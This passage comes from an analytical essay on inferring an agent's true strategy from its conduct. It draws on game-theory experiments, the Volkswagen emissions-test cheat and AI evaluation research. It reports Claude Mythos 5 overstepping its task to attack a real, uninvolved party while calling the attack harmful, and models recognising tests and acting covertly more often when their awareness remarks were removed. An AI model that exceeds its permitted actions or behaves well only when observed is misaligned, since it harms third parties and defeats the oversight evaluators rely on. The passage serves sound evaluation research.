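This method avoids Roxanne's mistake of trusting her fuel gauge to show that it was reliable. Computing the similarity score doesn't require believing the model's report, and the score could be low however convincing the report sounds. The owner would be in a similar position if she could check, without having to believe the manager's statement, whether it had the same origin as his conduct.

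But someone still has to establish that a high score means a faithful report, and Atkinson and colleagues could do so only because they had already sorted the models by comparing their reports with their choices. This isn't circular, because a score calibrated on models whose reports can be checked could then be used on models whose reports can't. But the score would have to work the same way in both cases, and the reason to think so is weak. The calibration used five-part preferences with a simple formula, whereas an evaluator would want to use the score on a model's loyalties or hidden aims. All the faithful models were also derived from one parent model and all the unfaithful ones from another, so this comparison can't show by itself whether the score detects faithfulness or some other difference between the two parents.

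The scores of faithful and unfaithful models also overlap. If they roughly follow bell curves with the spreads that Atkinson and his colleagues report, about 70 percent of faithful models and 12 percent of unfaithful ones would score above 0.2. A score above 0.2 would then be about 6 times as likely to come from a faithful model as from an unfaithful one, while a lower score would be only about 3 times as likely to come from an unfaithful model as from a faithful one. The researchers likewise conclude that a high score is good evidence of faithfulness, that a low score is not strong evidence against it, and that the method separates groups of models better than individual ones.

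The unfaithful models in this experiment were also ignorant rather than deceitful. To lie about a plan it knows, a model has to draw on that knowledge, so it might well use the same components to carry out the plan and to lie about it. The score can suggest that a model has access to what it is describing, but not whether the description is truthful. Training models to confess may help more with truthfulness.

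### A model that called an attack harmful and carried it out

An agent that accurately answers a question about right and wrong may not act on its answer. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model's task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but it had access to the real internet, and its usual safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to compromise a software project whose owner had nothing to do with the test. The institute's summary, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), reports that no real-world harm resulted.

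During the run, Mythos 5 had described the person it was targeting as a simulated character. If it believed this, its conduct might have been an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation for the institute by replaying the episode with simulated tools and no internet connection. They restarted the model from a summary of its work just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the person was real and uninvolved. Some copies of the model continued the task, while others, given the same summary, answered questions about it.

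With about four additions, the copies that were asked questions answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and fell outside the task. The copies that carried on with the task kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. Preparing an attack counted as attacking. Most runs stopped only when the researchers added a section that explicitly forbade the attack, and 3 of 25 still went ahead.

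Mythos 5 was the clearest case, but six of the seven models compared, from Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would hurt real people. The seventh did not attack, but it also seemed more alert to the possibility that it was being tested. The result depends partly on the question, since the researchers found a clear gap between words and conduct in three models when they asked only whether the person was real.

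This differs from the failures in *Strangers to Themselves* because nobody had asked Mythos 5 to predict its own behaviour. It correctly judged an act to be harmful. An evaluator reassured by this would have been assuming that the model acts on its judgements when it has a task to finish, but even a person can sincerely believe an act is harmful and still do it.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that training may have taught Mythos 5 to respond well to direct questions but not to behave as well on long, difficult tasks, though they lacked the information about its training to settle this. They also found signs of what they call motivated reasoning. The model often concluded that its target was simulated on grounds that didn't support this, while they found no clearly bad arguments for the opposite conclusion. In one set of runs, they asked the model about the person after every step of the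 task. As the task went on, it answered more often that the person was not real, although the evidence didn't support that answer. An evaluator who asked only at the start would therefore have received a more accurate answer than the model gave by the end.

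## Working out a strategy from recorded choices

The logs record that Mythos 5 attacked, so we can know this without believing anything it said. Watching an agent avoids the circularity of asking it about itself, but a strategy also covers situations that haven't come up yet. If the shop's till is never short for a month, that fits many strategies, including some under which the manager robs the owner in the spring. To choose among them, the owner has to make assumptions about which strategies people follow and how often they make mistakes, and those assumptions can be wrong too.

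### Four strategies with one record

Suppose that Artemis and Calliope play the prisoner's dilemma over and over, and both cooperate in each of the first ten rounds. Calliope wants to know which strategy Artemis is following. Here are four possibilities:

- *Always Cooperate* cooperates whatever the partner does.
- *Tit-for-Tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous choice.
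- *Grim* cooperates until the partner defects once, and then defects for ever.
- *Count Ten* cooperates for ten rounds and defects from round eleven on, whatever the partner does.

All four strategies would have produced the choices that Calliope has seen, which makes them *observationally equivalent* on this record. Allowing for mistakes doesn't distinguish them either. If players do the opposite of what their strategy prescribes in 5 percent of rounds, the probability of ten acts of cooperation is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.60, under each of the four, so the likelihood ratio between any two is 1. The same record is overwhelming evidence against the strategy of always defecting, since a player using it would cooperate by mistake ten times in a row only about once in ten trillion games.

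Further rounds of mutual cooperation would count against Count Ten but not against Count Twenty. Suppose Calliope thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Artemis plans to defect in the first hundred rounds, with the first defection equally likely to come in any of them. Leaving slips aside, ten cooperative rounds lower that chance only to 47 percent, and fifty lower it to 33 percent. However long the cooperation lasts, Calliope can't use it to tell Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat and Grim apart, because they differ only in how they respond to a defection.

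Calliope can find out more by defecting once herself, in round eleven, and then going back to cooperation. The strategies now predict different choices. Suppose that Artemis cooperates in round eleven and defects in rounds twelve and thirteen:

| Strategy | Predicted choices in rounds 11, 12 and 13 | Slips needed to explain what Artemis did | Probability of what she did | Confidence afterwards, from 25% |
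|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | cooperate, cooperate, cooperate | 2 | 0.002 | 0.25% |
| Tit-for-Tat | cooperate, defect, cooperate | 1 | 0.045 | 4.75% |
| Grim | cooperate, defect, defect | 0 | 0.857 | 90.25% |
| Count Ten | defect, defect, defect | 1 | 0.045 | 4.75% |

Round eleven separates Count Ten from the rest, round twelve separates Always Cooperate from Tit-for-Tat and Grim, and round thirteen separates Tit-for-Tat from Grim. Each slip needed to fit a strategy to Artemis's choices makes that strategy 19 times less probable (0.95 divided by 0.05). If Calliope keeps cooperating and Artemis defects again in round fourteen, the ratio in favour of Grim over Tit-for-Tat rises from 19 to 361. The ratio between Grim and Count Ten stays at 19, because both defect in every round from the twelfth on. Only Artemis's choice in round eleven helps Calliope tell those two apart, so she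 would have to start a new game to get more evidence.

She may also lose points by running the experiment. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 when only one defects), she gets 8 points in the three rounds if Artemis plays Tit-for-Tat, instead of 9. If Artemis plays Grim, she gets 5 and can never again get more than 1 a round, because the test that identifies Grim also ends the cooperation. Romero and Rosokha (2023) point out in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that someone who plays Tit-for-Tat can't tell whether a cooperative partner is playing Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat or Grim. They suggest that some people act partly at random to find out.

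### Estimating the strategies in a group

Researchers who study repeated games usually have the choices of many people and want to know what share of them follows each strategy. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced the standard way of doing this in 2011, the *strategy frequency estimation method*. The researcher writes down a list of candidate strategies. She then takes each person's record and counts, for each strategy on the list, the rounds in which the person did what it prescribes (*C*) and the rounds in which they did not (*E*). Romero and Rosokha (2017), in *Constructing Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, give the rest in a simple form. If *β* is the probability that people follow their strategy in any one round, then the probability of person *i*'s record under strategy *k* is

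*P<sub>ik</sub>* = *β*<sup>*C*</sup>(1 − *β*)<sup>*E*</sup>.

This is the calculation Calliope made, with *β* at 0.95. But the researcher doesn't know *β*, nor the share *φ<sub>k</sub>* of people who follow each strategy. She looks for the values of both that make the following sum as large as possible:

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ln(Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *φ<sub>k</sub>P<sub>ik</sub>*).

The inner sum is the probability of one person's record if that person's strategy were drawn at random from the mixture. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities across people is a convenient way to multiply them. The estimates are the mixture and the error rate, 1 − *β*, that make the whole set of records most probable.

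Two weaknesses follow from the formula. First, if everybody in the data always cooperates, *P<sub>ik</sub>* is the same for Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat and Grim, so any division of the group among the three fits equally well. Second, the method can only report strategies on the list. Suppose that half of a group plays Tit-for-Tat and half plays Grim, that nobody makes mistakes, and that each person has faced Calliope's thirteen rounds. If the list contains only Always Cooperate, Always Defect and Tit-for-Tat, each Grim player matches Tit-for-Tat in twelve rounds out of thirteen, far better than either alternative. The method then estimates that 100 percent of the group plays Tit-for-Tat, with an error rate of about 4 percent. The fit looks good and the errors look like occasional carelessness, but half the group is playing a strategy that never forgives a defection.

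### Plans that play for their authors

To test how well the method works on people, we need to know their real strategies. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, got people to reveal them. After each round, the game continued with a fixed probability. This probability ranged from 50 to 95 percent across treatments, so the average game length ranged from 2 to 20 rounds.

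Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment had three phases. Subjects first made a choice in each round. Then they also wrote down a plan while still playing. In the last phase, the plan played in their place for real money. A plan specified what to do in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. This allows 32 plans, including Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Tit-for-Tat and Grim, but none that need a longer memory, such as Count Ten. In another treatment, subjects could therefore choose from a menu of more complex strategies.

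Always Defect, Tit-for-Tat and Grim made up most of the plans. Romero and Rosokha report that in the treatment with the longest games, 25 percent of plans were Tit-for-Tat, 22 percent Always Defect and 6 percent Grim. Writing plans did not change how much people cooperated. The mix of plans changed systematically with the payoffs and the expected length of the game, so what an agent does in one setting may be a poor guide to its strategy in a setting with different rewards.

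Dal Bó and Fréchette then estimated the strategies from the choices alone and compared the results with the plans. The method recovered the plans fairly well, but only under certain conditions, one of which is presumably that games last long enough. Telling Tit-for-Tat from Grim takes at least three rounds, because the partner has to defect in one round and cooperate in the next before the player's response can show the difference. When each round has an even chance of being the last, three games in four end before the third round.

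A plan of this kind is a self-report that binds its author. A subject who wrote "cooperate" in her plan cooperated and received the resulting payoff, whether or not she had meant what she wrote. She also had no one to impress, because the plan was used to play the game and not to persuade a partner. Nobody therefore has to ask whether she was honest. An owner can sometimes do the same, for instance by letting the manager write the rule for refunds and having the cash register apply it. She then knows how refunds will be handled without judging his character.

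But she knows it only while the rule stays locked. Romero and Rosokha used the same three stages with 82 students at Purdue University, in games averaging 20 rounds. While subjects were free to override their rules, they did so in 4 percent of choices, and in only 2 percent by the last game before the rules took over. But when one group went back to choosing for themselves after thirty games on automatic, cooperation rose from 56 to 76 percent, though the comparison is a little uneven because one of that group's three sessions ran out of time. Romero and Rosokha think the subjects kept learning while they watched their rules play. The rules were very accurate reports of what people meant to do when they wrote them, but by the end many of those people evidently wanted to do something else.

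### A planned defection that looks like a slip

Subjects in Romero and Rosokha's experiment could write rules of the form "if the last few rounds went like this, then do that", with as long a memory as they liked. These rules revealed behaviour that five-entry plans cannot express. Forty of the 82 subjects at some point had a rule to defect after two or more rounds of mutual cooperation, and 33 of them used it. Romero and Rosokha suggest that such a rule lets a player check whether the partner will tolerate exploitation, which is most profitable in a long game.

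These rules reduced cooperation considerably. In simulations that matched all the subjects' strategies against one another, cooperation fell from 69 percent in the first four rounds of a game to 54 percent in the last four. When Romero and Rosokha deleted every rule that looked back more than one round, it fell only from 69 to 66 percent.

Yet an analyst who saw only the choices would hardly have noticed. The table compares the strategies that the standard method estimated from subjects' choices with those that Romero and Rosokha found by grouping together written strategies that behaved alike:

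| Strategy | Estimated from choices | Found in the written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 33% | 30% |
| Grim | 12% | 21% |
| Always Defect | 12% | 12% |
| Tit-for-Tat, but defecting in the first round | 10% | 12% |
| Two defections in return for each one | 10% | 9% |
| Defecting only after two defections in a row | 7% | 6% |
| Always Cooperate | 6% | 4% |

The two columns agree well except on Grim. But both classify each person by the familiar strategy their play most resembles, so a player who follows Tit-for-Tat except for an occasional planned betrayal would count as Tit-for-Tat.

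Romero and Rosokha tested this with 82 simulated players whose strategies they knew and who all made mistakes in 5 percent of rounds. The group cooperated 51 percent of the time when no player had a rule to defect after three rounds of mutual cooperation, and 35 percent when all of them did. The estimated share of each strategy barely changed (Tit-for-Tat stayed at 30 percent and Grim went from 20 to 18). Only the estimated error rate reflected the new rule, rising from 5 to 9 percent, because the method counted deliberate defections as mistakes.

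For judging trustworthiness, this is the most worrying result in the literature on estimating strategies. Investors and owners need to detect an agent that behaves well until the other side relaxes, but the usual analysis counts that strategy as noise around a cooperative one.

### How far the list decides the answer

Romero and Rosokha describe two analyses of the same treatment from Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment that reached very different conclusions. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) estimated that 55 percent of the subjects played Tit-for-Tat. Breitmoser (2015) estimated that 90 percent played Semi-Grim, a strategy that cooperates after both players have cooperated and defects after both have defected. If only one player cooperated, Semi-Grim chooses at random, with the same odds whichever player it was. The two analyses used different lists of candidate strategies, and only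 Breitmoser's included Semi-Grim.

Romero and Rosokha had people build their own strategies. Each subject used sliders to set the chance of cooperating, from 0 to 100 percent, in the first round and after each possible result of the previous round. This allowed about ten billion possible strategies, yet around 30 percent of subjects built exactly Tit-for-Tat, Grim or Always Defect, and another 25 percent came close. Most strategies included some randomness, but subjects used less of it as they gained experience.

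None of the subjects built Semi-Grim, and the most common random strategies they built were looser versions of Tit-for-Tat. After a round in which only one player cooperated, these are more likely to cooperate if that player was the partner. Yet when Romero and Rosokha ran the estimation on the same subjects' choices with Breitmoser's types, Semi-Grim was one of the most popular strategies, presumably because it was the closest on the list to what people were doing. When the list contained only deterministic strategies, the method classified the looser versions as exact Tit-for-Tat, Grim and Always Defect.

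This doesn't prove that nobody plays Semi-Grim. People who have to write a strategy down may think more in terms of rules than people who just choose. A later analysis of 32 treatments by Backhaus and Breitmoser also favoured Semi-Grim, but it too worked from choices, and choices had already pointed to Semi-Grim in a group with no Semi-Grim players. A good fit shows that a strategy matched the choices better than the others on the list of candidates, which is weak support if the list was poor.

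### What people infer when the record cannot decide

Statistical methods at least make the list of candidate strategies explicit. A person watching another person also has a list, usually without being aware of it. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, Cusson and Engle-Warnick (2013) found out some of what is on it. They showed 46 people nine ten-round histories of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to draw the strategy that had most likely produced one player's choices. Participants drew each strategy as a diagram, with circles for choices and arrows for moves from one circle to another. For one history picked at random, they earned $2 for every round their diagram got right, and $5 more if it exactly matched somebody else's.

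When only one simple strategy fitted, people often found it. Forty of the 46 recognised Always Cooperate, and half recognised Tit-for-Tat. In three other histories more than one strategy fitted perfectly:

| Strategies that fitted | Drew Grim | Drew Tit-for-Tat | Drew a counting strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim, Count Four | 23 | – | 4 |
| Grim, Tit-for-Tat, Count Four | 21 | 11 | 1 |
| Grim, Tit-for-Tat | 18 | 12 | – |

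The remaining participants drew something else. The difference between Grim and Tit-for-Tat in the bottom row could be due to chance, but chance doesn't explain the preference for either over counting. When people saw a player cooperate four times and then stop, they concluded that her partner had provoked her, and hardly anyone thought she had planned to stop after four rounds.

Participants may have preferred Grim to Count Four partly because Grim takes two circles to draw rather than five, and because the bonus for matching another participant rewarded the obvious answer. But another history suggests that people do tend to see retaliation. Both players cooperated for three rounds and first defected in round four. The player in question cannot have been reacting to a defection she hadn't yet seen, and only Count Three fitted her choices. Seventeen people drew Count Three, but twelve drew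 Grim, even though Grim would have cooperated in round four. About a quarter of the participants therefore explained a planned defection as retaliation.

Someone assessing a business partner or a manager may well make the same mistake and see a betrayal that was coming anyway as a reaction to some slight. That explanation is attractive because it implies that good treatment would have prevented the betrayal.

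Participants erred in the other direction when the record contained a mistake. Grim, Tit-for-Tat and Count Four each fitted one history in nine rounds out of ten, but only 13 people chose any of them. Another 33 built their own strategies, with an average of about four circles. Cusson and Engle-Warnick think many of these participants were trying to account for every choice. This is always possible with enough circles, because a strategy with a separate instruction for each round can reproduce any record, but such a strategy predicts nothing about round eleven.

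### What behaviour reveals about motives

People often predict someone's behaviour by considering what that person wants. If the owner knew that the manager wanted her good opinion more than her money, she might feel able to say what he would do in situations new to both of them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't establish what he wants, however much of it she sees.

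They grant the observer far more than she could ever have, namely complete knowledge of the agent's strategy. To work out the preferences behind it, she has to divide the strategy into two parts: a set of preferences *R*, and a way of choosing *p* that turns preferences into actions. The only requirement is that *p* applied to *R* gives the strategy she has seen. Any preferences whatever can meet it if she pairs them with a suitable way of choosing. Take a manager who leaves the till full on every possible occasion:

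| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To keep the owner's trust | He does what best serves his aim |
| Nothing in particular | He follows a fixed habit, regardless of his aims |
| To ruin the owner's trust | He does what serves his aim worst |

All three managers always behave identically. The last one sounds absurd because the owner believes that people mostly pursue their aims with some competence, but he did not learn that from watching this manager. Everyone also forgets, procrastinates or misjudges odds at times, so an observer has to decide which of a man's actions express his wishes and which are mistakes.

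When many explanations fit, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue that preferring the simplest doesn't help. Reversing both the preferences and the way of choosing barely lengthens the program, so the would-be saboteur is about as simple as the loyal manager. The creature of habit may be simpler than either. A realistic account of a person's wishes and weaknesses, by contrast, has to specify many biases and how strong each is. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that this last part of the argument is a conjecture.

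In their smaller, more believable example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting very confidently. Instead of folding, Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. Perhaps she wants to win, and judges from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have that pair. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by losing, and judges from his manner that he does have it. Opposite aims, combined with different ways of judging the odds, lead to the same call.

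The main objection is that the argument proves too much. A physicist explains events by combining laws of nature with starting conditions, and this division has the same problem. She could propose that the universe started empty and that the only law is "everything happens exactly as it did". If such strange rivals discredited Occam's razor, they would discredit it in physics too, and few people think they do. Also, showing that an odd explanation is *almost* as simple as the best one doesn't show that Occam's razor favors the odd one. The realistic account of a person may be long and still be the shortest way to generate everything the person does.

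That objection weakens the conjecture, but the reversed pair remains a very close rival. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* adds a reason to treat preferences differently from physics. An engineer can use either of two physical theories that make exactly the same predictions, but the choice between two such accounts of Alice's preferences matters a great deal to someone trying to give her what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about machines meant to do that.

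Calliope and the owner, like the engineer, want to know what another agent will do, so explanations that agree about every possible situation can't mislead them. But they have seen only some situations, and explanations that agree on those may disagree on the next. For example, an observer could tell Alice's two possible motives apart by watching her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. In interpreting that hand, though, the observer would again assume that Alice pursues her aims sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann don't object to such assumptions. People share many of them, which is why they often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that an observer who could tell what the steps of Alice's thinking stood for could look at how she reaches her decision, such as whether she calculates from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

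### Choosing what to watch for

An observer should write her list of candidate strategies before she looks at the record, and the untrustworthy ones need the most care. If she starts with the record, she will probably think first of a strategy that is decent and fits, and she may never get round to one that is treacherous and fits equally well. Next to each strategy she can note what would distinguish it from honesty. The shop owner's list might begin like this:

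| The manager's strategy | When it would differ from honesty |
|---|---|
| Steals only when the till holds more than £1,000 | On an evening when it does |
| Steals only after his three-month trial period | After the trial period |
| Takes sums too small to notice | Whenever she counts to the last penny |
| Steals only if he feels badly treated | After she refuses him a pay rise |

She would learn something about the top row from one evening with £1,200 in the till, but nothing from thirty more with £400. She can arrange such an evening by not going to the bank. She doesn't need to run a test if all the strategies on her list predict the same result. She can't decently stage some situations, such as treating the manager badly to see whether he steals, so she has to wait for one to arise. Others may come only once, like Artemis's choice in round eleven. In that case she could try to get a plan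 that will be carried out automatically, or keep the amount at stake small.

She should also check when the apparent mistakes happened, because a few shortages that could easily be put down to wrong change may still follow a pattern. Suppose the till came up short on three evenings out of a hundred, and all three were among the only ten evenings when it held more than £1,000. If the shortages came from carelessness unrelated to the amount in the till, all three would fall on those ten evenings only about once in 1,350 times. The check is fair only if she had the £1,000 strategy on her list beforehand, because someone who searches a hundred evenings for any pattern at all is likely to find one.

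A manager who steals only when he is sure nobody will count the till can pass every test in the table if he knows that the owner is testing him.

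## Finding out whether good conduct depends on being watched

Suppose the shop owner counts the till every evening for a month while the manager stands beside her, and it is full each time. A thief who expects the count will leave the till full, just as an honest man will. Counting gives her information about the manager, but it also gives him a reason to behave well, and the more his good behavior depends on the count, the less a full till shows about his character.

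### Allocators who knew the next investor would look

In *Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you*, Bracht and Feltovich (2009) separated these two effects in the trust game. The payoffs were again 4 each if the allocator split and 8 for an allocator who kept everything. The 240 subjects, mostly undergraduates in London and Exeter, played fifteen rounds in fixed roles with changing, anonymous partners.

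Everyone began with five rounds of the plain game. In the last ten rounds, one group kept playing this game. In a second group, allocators could first send a message saying whether they would split or keep. In a third, the computer showed the investor what the allocator had done the last time somebody trusted him with money. A fourth group had both features. All players knew the rules, so an allocator always knew whether the next investor would see what he did.

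| What the investor saw in rounds 6–15 | Allocators who split, rounds 1–5 | Investors who handed over money, rounds 6–15 | Allocators who split, rounds 6–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.6% | 40.0% | 40.8% |
| A message | 48.2% | 40.5% | 39.9% |
| The allocator's previous choice | 38.6% | 63.3% | 82.5% |
| Both | 50.0% | 71.2% | 87.7% |

Messages made no clear difference, with or without observation. They were bare announcements sent by computer, unlike the free-form promises that worked in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment. Showing investors a single past choice roughly doubled the rate of splitting.

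The table alone doesn't prove that anyone behaved better. Investors who could see an allocator's past choice handed over their money 82.8 percent of the time after a split and 17.9 percent of the time after a keep. If 40 percent of allocators always split and 60 percent always kept, whether or not they were watched, the splitters would receive most of the money and so make most of the choices. The recorded rate of splitting would rise from 40 to about 75 percent even if no allocator changed his behaviour.

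Two other results rule this out as the whole explanation. In round six, investors had no past choices to look at yet, but allocators who knew that the next investor would see their choice already split more often than the others. In the last one or two rounds, these allocators' rate of splitting fell steeply, to about the level in the groups without observation. The people and the payoffs were the same, but there was no longer a later investor to impress, so observation had been producing much of the good conduct that investors saw.

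A selfish allocator had good reason to act this way. Keeping everything gained him 4 units immediately but cut his chance of receiving money in the next round by 65 percentage points. If he planned to keep all 8 units in that round, the lower chance cost him 5.2 units on average. Splitting therefore earned him more as long as the next investor would look at his record and act on it. Investors largely stopped acting on it in the final round, which also removed the selfish reason to split in the round before.

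Bracht and Feltovich suggest two explanations for the pattern and say their experiment can't distinguish between them. One comes from a 1982 model by David Kreps and others. If a few allocators prefer to split, the others earn more by imitating them until near the end. Some allocators split even in the last round, so there do seem to be a few who prefer it. The other explanation is that people don't reason backwards far enough. In standard theory, a selfish allocator keeps the money in the last round, so nobody should trust him then. That makes a good record worthless in the round before, and so on back to the start, but few people follow such a chain for ten steps.

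The results can be turned into a rough likelihood ratio. Suppose 40 percent of allocators would split the money with nobody looking, 80 percent split it when the next investor will see, and everyone in the first group is also in the second. Then half of the splits that investors see come from allocators who would have kept the money in private. Seeing a split raises an investor's confidence that the allocator would split in private only from 40 to 50 percent, a ratio of 1.5. That is not enough to trust him in a final round, where she needs better than even odds. Seeing him keep the money is much stronger evidence, because under these assumptions everyone who would split in private also splits in public.

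Even how often an allocator had split while unobserved in the first five rounds did not predict whether he split later. This estimate is imprecise because allocators had made, on average, fewer than three choices each by then.

### Conduct that carried over from a game to a loan

Behaviour in a test can still predict behaviour outside it. For *Using Experimental Economics to Measure Social Capital and Predict Financial Decisions*, Karlan (2005) ran a trust game with members of a lending programme in Peru and looked up their loans a year later. The programme lent to groups of about thirty poor women, each responsible for the others' debts as well as her own. In the game, each player received three coins, worth roughly half a day's income. The first player could pass any number of her coins to the second, Karlan's team doubled that amount, and the second returned as many as she liked.

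Of the 397 second players, 307 received something and so had a choice to make. A woman who returned half of what she received was 7.4 percentage points less likely to default on her loan than one who returned a quarter, and 6.1 points less likely to leave the programme because of default or a breach of discipline. About a quarter of all members left for those reasons during the year, so the 6.1-point difference is substantial. Both differences remained after Karlan allowed for age, education, culture and how close the members lived to one another. Answers to the survey questions about whether most people are trustworthy, fair and helpful also predicted repayment, which supports what Glaeser and colleagues found among Harvard allocators.

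The game may not have measured what these women would do unobserved. Each player knew who her partner was, and three quarters of the pairs belonged to the same lending group. Second players who lived further from the rest of their group returned less, which Karlan admits could reflect weaker fear of reprisal. The loans also depended on social pressure, because a missed payment would be hard to hide at the weekly meetings. A woman who cared a great deal about her neighbours' opinion would have behaved well in both settings.

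Karlan tested one version of this worry by checking whether the game predicted repayment better when the partners came from the same group. He found no difference and concluded that the game measured something about the person. But his estimate of the difference was very imprecise, and borrowers were always under their neighbours' scrutiny. The study therefore supports carrying a judgement from one setting with mild social pressure to another. An owner can reasonably use it to predict how a manager who was fair with colleagues will treat customers when colleagues are present, but it offers much less support for leaving him alone with the till.

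### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Car makers must show regulators that their models meet legal pollution limits. In the early 2010s, diesel cars sold in the United States could emit no more than 0.07 grams per mile of nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. In the official test, the car ran on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed sequence of speeds.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation that wanted to show how clean American diesels were.

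| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times |
| BMW X5 | Mostly at or below it |

Both Volkswagens met the limit when the researchers had them tested in a Californian regulator's laboratory. Some difference between laboratory and road results was to be expected, because cars often pollute more on hills or in heavy traffic than on rollers. But the same portable instruments showed the BMW staying mostly within the limit, and such equipment is too accurate to be wrong by a factor of fifteen.

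The researchers published their figures in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much on the road. The regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company could explain the results. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised the official test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. The EPA said that about 482,000 cars in the United States were affected and that they emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen put the worldwide total at about 11 million.

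Repeating the official test, however accurately, could not have revealed this, because a clean car and a car with this software would both have passed every time. Measuring the cars in ordinary use worked because they could not detect the measurement. But it came late, since the first of these cars had gone on sale with the 2009 models, and the road figures showed only that something was wrong. The company admitted that the cause was deliberate only after more than a year of further testing and a threat to its sales.

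### Whether AI models recognise a test

An AI model can often tell a test from ordinary use just by reading the text it is given, without special software. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). It correctly labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from each kind of standard test as tests, and mistook only 5.38 percent of real conversations for tests. It relied mostly on obvious features such as exam-style questions. In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying the model out or wanted help with schoolwork.

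Smaller, openly available models do worse. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 of them and found that 24 could separate tests from real conversations better than chance. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model scored 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people. On prompts where an exam-like format no longer indicated a test, the best score dropped to 0.62. Two of the models that had done well, versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, fell to chance, apparently because they had been recognising tests by their layout.

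A model that can identify a test when asked may not have recognized it as a test while working. Researchers usually check by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In tests designed to tempt GPT-5.2 into scheming or cheating, Williams and colleagues found such remarks in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of samples, depending on the type of test, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations.

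If a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, that shows very little about whether it knows. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted in 2.3 percent of cases, down from 11.0 percent. An evaluator who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests, when it had become much better at recognising them.

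Researchers have therefore looked in models' internal activity for signs that they recognize a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that a simple statistical measure of that activity separated tests from real conversations in all six models they studied, though far from perfectly. At least 93.9 percent of each model's answers gave no hint that the model recognized a test, and the measure barely predicted which answers did.

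Donnelly and colleagues tested such measures on a model they had trained to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it took a prompt to be a test, so that they would know the right answer. They also trained it not to mention testing in its reasoning. They then tried ten statistical measures and two newer kinds of method for reading the model's activity before the symbol appeared. None could reliably predict whether the symbol would appear. Evaluators can't yet rely on a model's internal activity to tell whether it thinks it is being tested.

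### Whether recognition changes what a model does

Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. The best-known evidence that it does comes from a 2025 study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information from the user. Across a wide range of tests unlike those in its training, the rate of covert action fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also remarked more often that it was being tested. It acted covertly more often when the researchers removed such remarks from its reasoning, and less often when they inserted them. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from the model recognising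 the tests, but how much is hard to establish.

Later results are more mixed. Donnelly and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Knecht and others in which inserting or removing such remarks had at most a small effect on open models' answers. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that withheld its verdict on a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

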